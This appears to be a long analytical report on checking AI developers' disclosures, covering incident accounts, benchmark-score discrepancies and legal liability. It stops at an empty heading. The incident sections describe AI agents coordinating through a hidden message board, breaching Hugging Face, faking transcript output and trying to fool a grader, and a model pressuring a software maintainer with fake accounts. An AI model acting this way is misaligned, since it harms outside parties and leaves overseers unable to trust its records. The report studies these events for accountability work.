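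Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* drew on the same document to report earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. The failure followed on 4 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, and the company resumed such tests on 7 July.

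OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the July failure did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Staff had identified the board on 27 June, so the information apparently did not reach those leaders. OpenAI described the 27 June alert in the body of the technical report, but omitted it from the table of key events at the end and from the 16-entry timeline in its summary post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A reader who used only the two chronologies would not learn that staff had considered the evaluation two weeks before the break-in and let it continue.

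Two statements in OpenAI's 28 July update also need careful reading. The first was that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. According to the technical report, a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's next product, Astra, regained administrator access to Artifactory on 19 July. That attack targeted OpenAI's systems, so the statement remains true. The second was that OpenAI had found no other activity as severe as the compromise of Hugging Face. Yet agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios. The statement is easier to defend if OpenAI meant only activity against outside companies.

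OpenAI also made counterfactual claims in the technical report, including that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Outsiders cannot check this without access to the system and the logs. OpenAI also acknowledged using hindsight to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour, so their success on the same incident is weak evidence that they would catch the next one.

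### What the outside team found

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. In METR's copy of the report, Wijk and colleagues describe Greenblatt as contracting with METR, so an assessor should count this as one investigation, not as agreement between two organisations. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

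OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal prototype and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face could count actions in its logs but not the agents behind them, so these numbers could only have come from OpenAI's records. The documents use several names for the prototype, including "Internal Model 1" in OpenAI's summary post and "HPIM" in the outside report, which readers could mistake for different models.

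The findings changed considerably as OpenAI supplied more data. During the first visit, the team received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the team took 15 messages about the attack and could trace only three to agents in that set. With a sample that small, the true share of traceable messages could be anywhere from about 7% to 45%, and a larger check by OpenAI put it at roughly 30%. OpenAI then searched for agents that had used the board and provided almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. The final set covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity. The team learned only at this stage that agents had falsified some of their records. The single two-day visit originally planned would have missed this.

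The accounts differ most on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to get test solutions. But according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task within hours of setting up the main board on 8 July. They believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, though OpenAI's version did not. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

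OpenAI's two documents of 26 August give different impressions of the agents' motives. In the technical report, the company said the agents were trying to steal solutions from Hugging Face. In the summary post, it still called looking up solutions a primary driver, but added that in many cases agents kept attacking days after they had found the correct answer, because of what they believed about the grader. The outside team's explanation fits the order of events better, since an agent that already has the answer has little reason to steal it. But motives varied. One coordinating agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs it was supposed to exploit, and others joined partly to help their peers. All of this comes from reasoning the agents wrote down, which may not fully explain what they did.

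OpenAI's summary post and the outside report also give different counts of the leaked Hugging Face credentials that an agent found on 10 July. OpenAI counted 14 working credentials and Wijk and colleagues counted two, though both reports quote the same line from the agent. OpenAI's figure is probably more accurate, because the investigators added part of this episode after they had left OpenAI's offices and no longer had the transcripts.

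Falsified records are a more serious problem because both reports depend on the logs. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, in which agents had faked some of their commands' recorded output. All the fakes they found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two statements conflict unless OpenAI meant logs other than the transcripts it gave the investigators.

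The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. Agents had gained administrator access to the computers that hosted the board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, because every attempt they had seen agents make to delete messages had failed. But they had no transcripts from the days when agents had the most power to tamper with the messages.

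### Scope, redactions and reactions

OpenAI set the period for the outside investigation, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The agreement excluded the earlier message boards in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The outside report therefore cannot confirm OpenAI's account of who saw which warning and when. It also leaves out three topics that the investigators had earlier proposed for such inquiries: whether the behaviour was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

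Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the agents had found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, when the outside team's period ended. A later OpenAI account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026), describes five agents that changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code on 19 July. The agents may therefore have come closest to their goal six days after the period covered by the outside team.

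OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. It limited the public report to 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed details of how it had trained and used the prototype. The team was allowed to say whether the redactions mattered, and wrote that, except where the report noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the team's conclusions. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation but provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

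The investigators needed those models because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The report is therefore less reliable on individual episodes than on the number of agents, which the investigators could check against the message board.

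Wijk and colleagues defended the arrangement, praising OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and calling the exercise "an excellent precedent" for investigations of this kind. In a footnote, they acknowledged that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this had affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. Readers therefore have reason to be wary of the report's tone, and perhaps of what it emphasises. Cotra has argued elsewhere, in a personal capacity, that evidence about such risks should be open to other experts, but most of the evidence in this case is not.

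In July, AI executives publicly demanded details from OpenAI, which promised a technical report without giving a date, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI published the report about a month later. Forlini then pointed out that it lacked the prompt OpenAI's researchers had given the agents, any computer code, and the messages between agents that OpenAI had shown at Black Hat. Hugging Face's timeline, by contrast, included code and evidence from its systems.

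Other documents fill some of these gaps. OpenAI's summary post quotes several of the agents' messages. Wijk and colleagues describe the prompt without reproducing it, and report that it clearly told agents to use only the intended flaw in each program. Their account counts against the idea that OpenAI had failed to tell the agents what was allowed.

Lawyers may eventually obtain more evidence. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios. California sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. For now, an assessor can cite the lawsuit only for what California alleges. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, internal messages from 27 June could show what staff knew when they let the evaluation continue.

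### One test, described by both sides

In another incident that July, UK AISI was evaluating Claude Mythos 5, supplied by its developer, Anthropic, with internet access on and hacking safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In October, UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

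The two organisations had different reasons to play the incident down. UK AISI had designed a test that could affect real people, and Anthropic had built the model. But Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which makes it hard to dismiss UK AISI's description as an excuse for its test design. The exchange gives less support to UK AISI's statement that no harm resulted, because the project's maintainer would be the best witness to any harm.

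UK AISI also replayed the scenario. A replay can test explanations for what happened in July, though it cannot establish what happened. One possible explanation was that the model had thought its target was fictional. When UK AISI told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often, although it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also stated more often that they were in a test, which may partly explain their better conduct.

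### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Sometimes the affected party does not know about an incident. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

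In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, which supports Anthropic's view of the impact in this instance. But they objected to the company's handling of it and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", Fortune and The Business Times reported in October.

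An assessor should separate how long Anthropic took to notice the false tip from how long it then waited to tell anybody, because taking two months to notice would indicate poor monitoring, while noticing at once and waiting two months would indicate a problem with candour. Police records can show when the tip arrived and when Anthropic made contact, but only Anthropic's records can show when its staff first noticed. The police also could not have known from the tip alone that an AI model had written it, so without Anthropic's disclosure there would probably have been no second account to compare.

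The same is true of the full list of cases, because each website's owner could confirm or dispute its own entry but couldn't tell whether Anthropic had left out someone else's. The word "minimal" is a judgement about all the cases together, so an assessor should attribute it to Anthropic.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

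The agreement between the press and the company is weaker evidence than it looks, because Reuters was repeating the Journal and Jain works for OpenAI. Outsiders can confirm that the October release did not happen, but they cannot test the reason because they never had access to the model. Cost or timing could also explain the decision. The Journal's specific findings about deception make the safety explanation more believable than a general reference to standards would. Test results for GPT-6.1 Astra, or confirmation from an outside evaluator who had seen them, would make it more believable still. An assessor could write that OpenAI withheld the model and attributed the decision to alignment tests.

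### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

Promises about internal resources can be as hard to check as accounts of incidents. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI announced a Superalignment team that would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised this work 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike were to lead the team.

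Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024), which cited about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work. They said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%.

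Leike's statement is valuable because Leike led the team and spoke under their own name. It supports the claim of a shortage but does not give a percentage. The stronger claim came from Fortune's half a dozen sources, some of whom may have belonged to the same small team, so their accounts can't be treated as fully independent. Still, one departing employee's grievance would not explain what all of them said.

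The wording of the promise makes it hard to say for certain whether OpenAI kept it. Many readers took it to mean a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, but the company had promised a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023. According to figures OpenAI published later, its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. A fifth of 0.2 gigawatts is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of 1.9 gigawatts. "Secured" might also include chips that the company had ordered but not yet received, which would make the promise larger. OpenAI also did not specify whether the team should get its share evenly over the four years or mostly at the end.

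An assessor could report from the 2024 evidence that the team's former leader described a shortage of computing power and that several unnamed people said the team never received its promised share. Somebody would need a record of the chip-hours the team used and a definition of the total to establish how far short OpenAI fell. If OpenAI had published both, in line with Brundage and colleagues' 2020 recommendation on measuring computing power, outsiders could have checked the promise by dividing the team's chip-hours by the total.

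## How often discrepancies have appeared

Developers' statements sometimes differ from outside evidence, as in the disputes over o3's FrontierMath score and the launch figures for GPT-6 Astra. These cases don't establish how often this happens, because calculating a rate requires the total number of claims checked, including all those found to be accurate.

Lists of known discrepancies don't show how common discrepancies are, because they leave out how many comparisons were checked. *Rollout Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting research on AI agents, lists 22 discrepancies in how people report success on a test. In one, two scores for the same LLaMA-65B weights on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, differ by 14.9 points. In another, two scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified differ by 15.6 points.

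Press attention makes discrepancies look more common than they are. News of the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3 reached Ghana, where BusinessGhana ran *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Far fewer outlets would have reported matching scores.

Suppose developers make 1,000 checkable claims in a year and 20 of them are wrong. Outsiders can check only 50, so they pick ones that look suspicious and catch ten of the 20 errors. The error rate among checked claims is 20%, ten times the true rate of 2%. If journalists cover all ten discrepancies and only two of the 40 confirmations, someone who follows the news coverage will see ten failures in 12 checks, or 83%.

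Limited access can hide discrepancies, because outsiders cannot test every claim. Chaudhury found only 21% of 61 published claims directly verifiable. Even if all of those had proved true, anywhere from zero to 79% of the 61 claims could have been false. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders cannot test some of the card's headline results because they depend on internal test frameworks or on configurations that Anthropic does not offer through its public interface. Simula adds that this is common in the industry and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google on some points. Counting discrepancies could therefore make a more open company look worse, because outsiders can test more of its claims.

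Outside checks are rare even for open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can test. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on such models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. In 22 of the 40, the developers had copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, so one wrong score can appear in several reports.

### Eight scores on GPQA Diamond

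Two studies give the total number of comparisons they made, so a discrepancy rate can be calculated. In the simpler one, Epoch AI compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, with scores from its own runs. For each of eight developers, it used the best-performing model that it had also tested itself. It divided the gap between the two scores by the standard error of its own score to get a z-score. It counted a gap as significant if the p-value, the probability that chance would produce a gap at least that large, was below 0.05.

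| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
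| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 (Mistral) | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

None of the gaps was significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation seems to be rare. It also found no evidence that developers inflated their scores by letting the model answer each question many times and submitting the most common answer.

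Mistral had not reported a GPQA result for its model, so for one of the eight scores Epoch AI used a third-party evaluator's result that Mistral had endorsed. Developers reported the other seven scores themselves, and six of those were higher than Epoch AI's. The seven scores were higher by an average of 1.1 percentage points, or about two questions out of 198. If each score were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch AI's, at least six of the seven would fall above it about 6% of the time.

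Whether chance can explain the 1.1 points depends on how many runs each developer averaged. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this benchmark. If the developers did the same, chance would rarely move the seven-model average by more than 0.8 points, but if they published single runs, a shift of 1.1 would not be unusual. A developer's score would also tend to be slightly higher if it published the best of several runs, or if the outside evaluator had technical problems. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes how companies that host open-weight models sometimes return empty or cut-off answers, which lower the score an outsider gets.

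The study could not have detected small exaggerations. A developer's score had to be about five points above Epoch AI's to count as significantly higher (3.9 points for Grok 4, 6.3 for Opus 4.1 and R1). The test would have missed even an overstatement of that size about half the time.

The standard errors are large partly because they treat the 198 questions as a sample from a bigger pool. But a developer that ran GPQA Diamond used the same 198, so an unusually easy or hard selection would affect both scores alike. Comparing answers question by question would detect much smaller gaps. Epoch AI's test also treats the developer's score as exact, which instead makes chance gaps look more significant than they are.

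Seven is also a small sample. If a share r of all such scores were discrepant, a random sample of seven would contain no discrepancies with probability (1 − r)⁷. That probability falls to 5% when

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35

At 95% confidence, the study rules out only discrepancy rates above about 35%. That holds only if the seven models were effectively a random sample and the test would have caught every discrepancy.

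The models in the table were not a random sample, and Epoch AI has found a large GPQA gap for a model that is not included. Anthropic claimed 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. Epoch AI got 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of three points, so the gap is 3.3 standard errors. Epoch AI attributed it to different settings but could not tell which ones. The model is not in the table because Opus 4.1 represents Anthropic there. Adding it would give one discrepancy in eight, but choosing a model because its score is known to be off would bias the count toward discrepancies, as lists of disputes do.

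### Why GPQA is a favourable case

GPQA Diamond is one of the easier benchmarks to reproduce because its questions and four possible answers are fixed, so testers differ mainly in how they word the instructions and how much randomness they allow. Epoch AI varied both for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss and got average scores from 74% to 80%, a spread that was not statistically significant with so few questions. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

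Developers also have a reason to be careful with GPQA, because they know outsiders routinely run it. The rate of discrepancies is probably higher on tests that fewer people run or that depend more on the harness. For instance, OpenAI's GPQA score for GPT-5 matched Epoch AI's, but its FrontierMath score for o3 did not.

The way outsiders set up their tests can also hide discrepancies. Epoch AI explains that people who test open-weight models through a hosting company often first try to replicate a known score to check that the host works properly. This is sensible because hosting faults are common, especially with new models. But a tester who keeps looking for faults until a low score matches the developer's will report fewer discrepancies than there are.

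Repeating the study with the current leading models would reveal little. In Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, GPT-6 Astra has the top score of 96.3%, which a developer could overstate by at most 3.7 points. A new study would need a harder benchmark and, ideally, several models from each developer.

### Scores from more than one organisation

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel and colleagues, June 2026) covered far more models and benchmarks. It used scores from *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a community repository that gathers results from leaderboards, papers and test logs but is neither a complete record nor a random sample. The repository had scores for 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, and 98.2% of those pairs had scores from only one party.

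Many of the single scores come from outsiders, so this does not mean that nobody checks 98% of developers' claims. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 383 of 401 models had only third-party results, six had only first-party results and 12 had both. Outsiders had therefore tested 12 of the 18 models for which the repository held a developer's own score. Scores that came only from the developer were most common on benchmarks for AI agents (15.1%) and least common on safety benchmarks (0.8%). This is unfortunate because the harness matters most on agent benchmarks.

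Reuel and colleagues give two very different rates for how often the parties disagreed. Scores differed by more than a set threshold in 7.2% of the roughly 900 pairs with more than one party. They also differed by more than the threshold in 94 (52%) of 181 "metric groups", in which more than one organisation had scored the same model on the same benchmark and metric.

The two rates have different denominators, although the appendix presents them as equivalent. Two organisations can report on the same model and benchmark using different metrics. For example, the repository files one MMLU-Pro score for GPT-4o under "COT correct", for answers the model reached by reasoning step by step, and Reuel and colleagues keep that separate from ordinary accuracy. A model-benchmark pair can therefore count as having several parties even if no two of its scores can be compared, and so cannot show a divergence.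 Since 181 groups can belong to at most 181 pairs, at least 700 of the 900 pairs apparently had nothing to compare. The 7.2% rate in effect counts these pairs as agreements. The 52% rate is the better estimate of how often comparable scores in this repository differ by more than the threshold.

It is still not the rate at which developers' claims fail, because some of the disagreements are between outside organisations. Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two may not have tested the same model. Three organisations reported GPT-5's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, with figures ranging from 84.7% (the website LLM Stats) to 98.9% (Artificial Analysis). An assessor who compared OpenAI's figure with just one of these could find a large discrepancy or none, depending on which one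 they looked up.

### The five per cent threshold

The threshold is 5% of the metric's range. Reuel and colleagues flag a group if

(highest score − lowest score) / (maximum possible − minimum possible) > 0.05

For a score out of 100, that means a gap of more than five points. The formula does not account for chance because it leaves out the number of questions and runs, and Reuel and colleagues list this as a limitation.

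Suppose two testers each run a benchmark once on a model whose true score is 70%, and its answers vary independently. With 30 questions, the two scores would differ by more than five points by chance about two-thirds of the time. With 198 questions, they would do so more than a quarter of the time. With 10,000 questions, they would almost never do so, but a four-point gap would be far too large to attribute to chance, and the formula would still not flag it. So the 52% includes some chance variation and leaves out some real differences.

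Popular models are also more likely to be flagged, because more organisations test them and the formula uses only the highest and lowest scores. If eight organisations test a model equally well, the gap between their highest and lowest scores will on average be about 2.5 times the gap between two organisations' scores.

Some flagged differences may come from mistakes in matching names. Different sources spell the same model or benchmark differently, so Reuel and colleagues wrote software to match the names and checked 200 results of each kind by hand. The software was right for 98.3% of models and 86.7% of metrics, but only 77.4% of benchmarks. Merging two different benchmarks can create a false divergence, and splitting one benchmark into two can hide a real one.

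### Missing test settings

A developer and an outsider had both reported scores for 180 of the 49,865 pairs, or 0.4%. The divergence rate for these pairs would be most relevant to an assessor, but the 52% rate also includes disagreements between outsiders.

Reuel and colleagues checked whether each record in the 180 pairs included the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For most benchmarks, these are the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. On average, third-party records included 16.6% of these settings and first-party records included 0.0%.

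The zero may partly reflect how scores reach the repository. Test software can save its settings automatically, but someone who copies a score from a launch post may get only the number, even if the company published the settings elsewhere. Either way, a reader who finds a ten-point gap in these records cannot tell whether it comes from a different set-up or a misstatement, so the database can show how often scores differ but not how often statements are false.

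### Rates by type of claim

Only benchmark scores have anything like a measured rate. For all four types of claim, selection can distort the picture in both directions.

| Type of claim | Rate the evidence supports | What makes discrepancies look more common | What makes them look rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 0–35% on GPQA Diamond, for gaps above about five points; no general rate | The press covers gaps, not matches | The best study used an easily reproduced test, and testers may adjust their set-ups until the scores match |
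| Training compute and cost | None | Analysts choose figures that look implausible, and readers mistake scope differences for errors | Many developers publish too little to contradict |
| Safety tests | None | Evaluators look where they expect trouble | Developers control access, and weak elicitation on both sides produces agreement |
| Internal events | None | Large incidents attract close scrutiny | Outsiders may never hear of events that stay inside the company |

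Large gaps on GPQA Diamond appear to be uncommon among leading developers' best models. A rate based on GPQA is probably too low for benchmark scores in general. The 52% from Reuel and colleagues is probably too high as a rate of discrepancies in developers' scores, because it includes chance variation and matching errors. The true rate for gaps of more than five points may well lie between the two, but neither study establishes that.

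Epoch AI checked the training compute reported for DeepSeek-V3 and found no contradiction. By the formula used for the seven GPQA scores, one consistent case is compatible with any discrepancy rate up to 95%. Analysts also did not choose V3 at random. Its low cost had aroused suspicion, which should make an error more likely, but a company with something to hide would probably not have published enough for outsiders to check. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

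The Belfer Center study of safety evaluations gives no discrepancy rate because it counted evaluators' findings, not developers' claims. Calculating a rate would require listing developers' claims and counting how many were contradicted by outside tests. It would also require separating claims that a model stays below a danger threshold from claims that its safeguards are adequate, as Vishwarupe and colleagues do. For threshold claims, known discrepancies probably understate the true number, because the developer's test and the outside test will usually agree if both are weak.

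Internal events are the hardest to count. In a 2026 *Science* editorial, *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that research models had compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credited the companies for reporting this but wrote that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify the events. That is slightly overstated in OpenAI's case, since Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself, though not who was behind it. Holz's description is fair for events that affect nobody outside the company.

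A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that the companies themselves decide which failures matter and what the public should know about them. This selection hides omissions more than misstatements, because outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company that disclosed ten incidents had ten or a hundred.

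## How much weight to give a disclosure that cannot be checked

For most kinds of developer claims, nobody has measured how often they are wrong, and a claim about a company's private records may never be checked by an outsider. An assessor who still has to decide how far to believe such a claim can use the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the developer is to make the statement if it is true than if it is false. If the developer would make the statement either way, the ratio is 1, and the statement should not change the assessor's confidence in the claim, even if it is true.

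The calculation takes one line:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

### An invented example

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 70% chance that a new model lacks some dangerous ability. The developer then announces that it looked for the ability and found none. The assessor judges that the developer would say this with probability 0.90 if the ability were absent and 0.45 if it were present. The ratio is 2, and the assessor's belief that the ability is absent rises to

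(0.70 × 0.90) / (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.45) = 0.63 / 0.765 = 0.82

If the developer would say "none found" with probability 0.80 even when the ability was present, the announcement provides almost no evidence. The likelihood ratio is only 1.125, and belief that the ability is absent rises to 0.72.

The 0.45 is consistent with honesty, because an honest developer whose tests detect the ability 55% of the time would miss it, and announce "none found", in the other 45% of cases. The figure would rise to 0.80 if the developer used the same tests but concealed about 64% of the cases it detected. It would also be 0.80 for an honest developer whose tests detect the ability only 20% of the time, so weak elicitation can make a reassurance as uninformative as lying can.

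These probabilities are the assessor's guesses, and two careful people could defend different ones. But the method shows how much the disagreement matters. If the probability that the ability is absent starts at 0.70, a ratio of 1.1 raises it to 0.72 and a ratio of 3 raises it to 0.88. An assessor who cannot choose between those ratios can still say that, after the announcement, there is at least a one-in-eight chance that the ability is present.

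### Damaging admissions

The developer could also have announced that the model has the ability, or published nothing about it. The table adds invented probabilities for both.

| What the developer does | Probability if the ability is absent | Probability if it is present | Belief afterwards that it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces "none found" | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Announces that the model has the ability | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
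| Publishes nothing about it | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

A company is 20 times as likely to make the admission if it is true as if it is false, because companies rarely have a reason to confess to something that did not happen. American courts use similar reasoning. Under Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, they can hear some second-hand statements that were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them.

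In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited the hearsay exception for statements against interest to the damaging parts of a longer account. Assessors could do the same. OpenAI's statement that its own models had attacked Hugging Face was a damaging admission, so it deserved belief. Its later assurance that it had found no other activity as severe was not damaging, and appearing in the same series of posts doesn't make it more credible.

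Admissions of dangerous ability can also serve as advertising, because customers and investors may be impressed by a model that its maker calls dangerously good at hacking. If a developer would make such an announcement with probability 0.20 when it was false, instead of 0.02, the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 2. Admissions of failure mostly don't have this problem, since a developer wouldn't attract customers by disclosing that it took two months to detect and report a false tip to the police.

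### What raises or lowers the ratio

A developer's interest in being believed lowers the ratio, because it makes a false statement more tempting. But a company will also publicize flattering claims that are true, so motive alone is no evidence that a claim is false. Motives also differ by audience. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's securities filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and that the company tells investors it will lose to rivals without this. A high figure for Claude's share of the work helps with those investors but could alarm a regulator.

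The risk a company takes by making a false statement depends on how likely exposure is and what the company would lose. When outsiders can't check a claim, exposure would come mostly from insiders. Thousands of employees may know whether a statement about their daily work is roughly right, but only a few may know the result of a single safety test. This risk deters only people who expect to be exposed. Meta denied having boosted Llama 4's scores, but its former chief AI scientist contradicted the company.

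Precise claims are easier to contradict, so a developer takes a greater risk in making a false one. "Most of our code" is true of any share above 50%, while "83%, counted by lines merged in June" is false if the count was 70%. But a number adds little precision if the company doesn't define what it counted, because the company can usually find some definition under which the number is right.

Past accuracy should also count, but a developer that is careful with GPQA scores may be careless about an internal survey that nobody else will see. A good record on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a developer's uncheckable claims are accurate. Better evidence would come from claims that outsiders could not check when the developer made them but did check later, for example after a lawsuit, though few such cases exist.

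A claim that cannot be checked directly may still fit or conflict with facts that outsiders can check. A conflict can be nearly decisive, for example when a company reports a training run larger than its chips could have performed. A fit is weaker evidence, because many false values may fit as well, and a careful liar would choose one of them.

### Legal liability

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, according to AGORA's database copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not make such a statement about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

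The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through help with weapons, certain autonomous crimes or a model's escape from control. A statement about how much code a model writes does not obviously concern any of these. The law also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest developer whose weak tests missed a dangerous ability would probably be protected if it announced that it had found none.

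Only large developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. Damage to Anthropic's reputation would cost it far more than the fine. Mowshowitz put the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

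The campaign group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no way to verify that companies keep their commitments. That is largely right, but two clauses make it more likely that a broken commitment will later be exposed. A developer that redacts a required document must keep the full version for five years. It also may not retaliate against employees responsible for addressing critical safety risks if they report a violation to the authorities. Amendments to the bill removed this protection for contractors.

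New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force, so it could not have penalised a false statement in 2026. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in the documents it required. Having to show that a developer acted knowingly makes a violation harder to prove, but including omissions makes the ban broader. The legislature later amended the act, so anyone relying on this clause should first check the current wording.

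Securities law is stricter. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over an untrue statement of a material fact in a company's registration statement without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The section applies to the registration statement as it stood when it took effect. Anthropic's registration statement had not taken effect by 17 November, when the company filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company can still revise the wording until the statement takes effect, although general anti-fraud rules apply to drafts too.

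A regulator has not necessarily checked a filing, though readers may assume it has. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate.

Liability can also make a disclosure less informative, even as it makes the disclosure more likely to be true. Lawyers who want to avoid a false statement may replace an exact figure with a minimum, leave a term undefined or remove the sentence.

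### Two claims about Claude's share of the work

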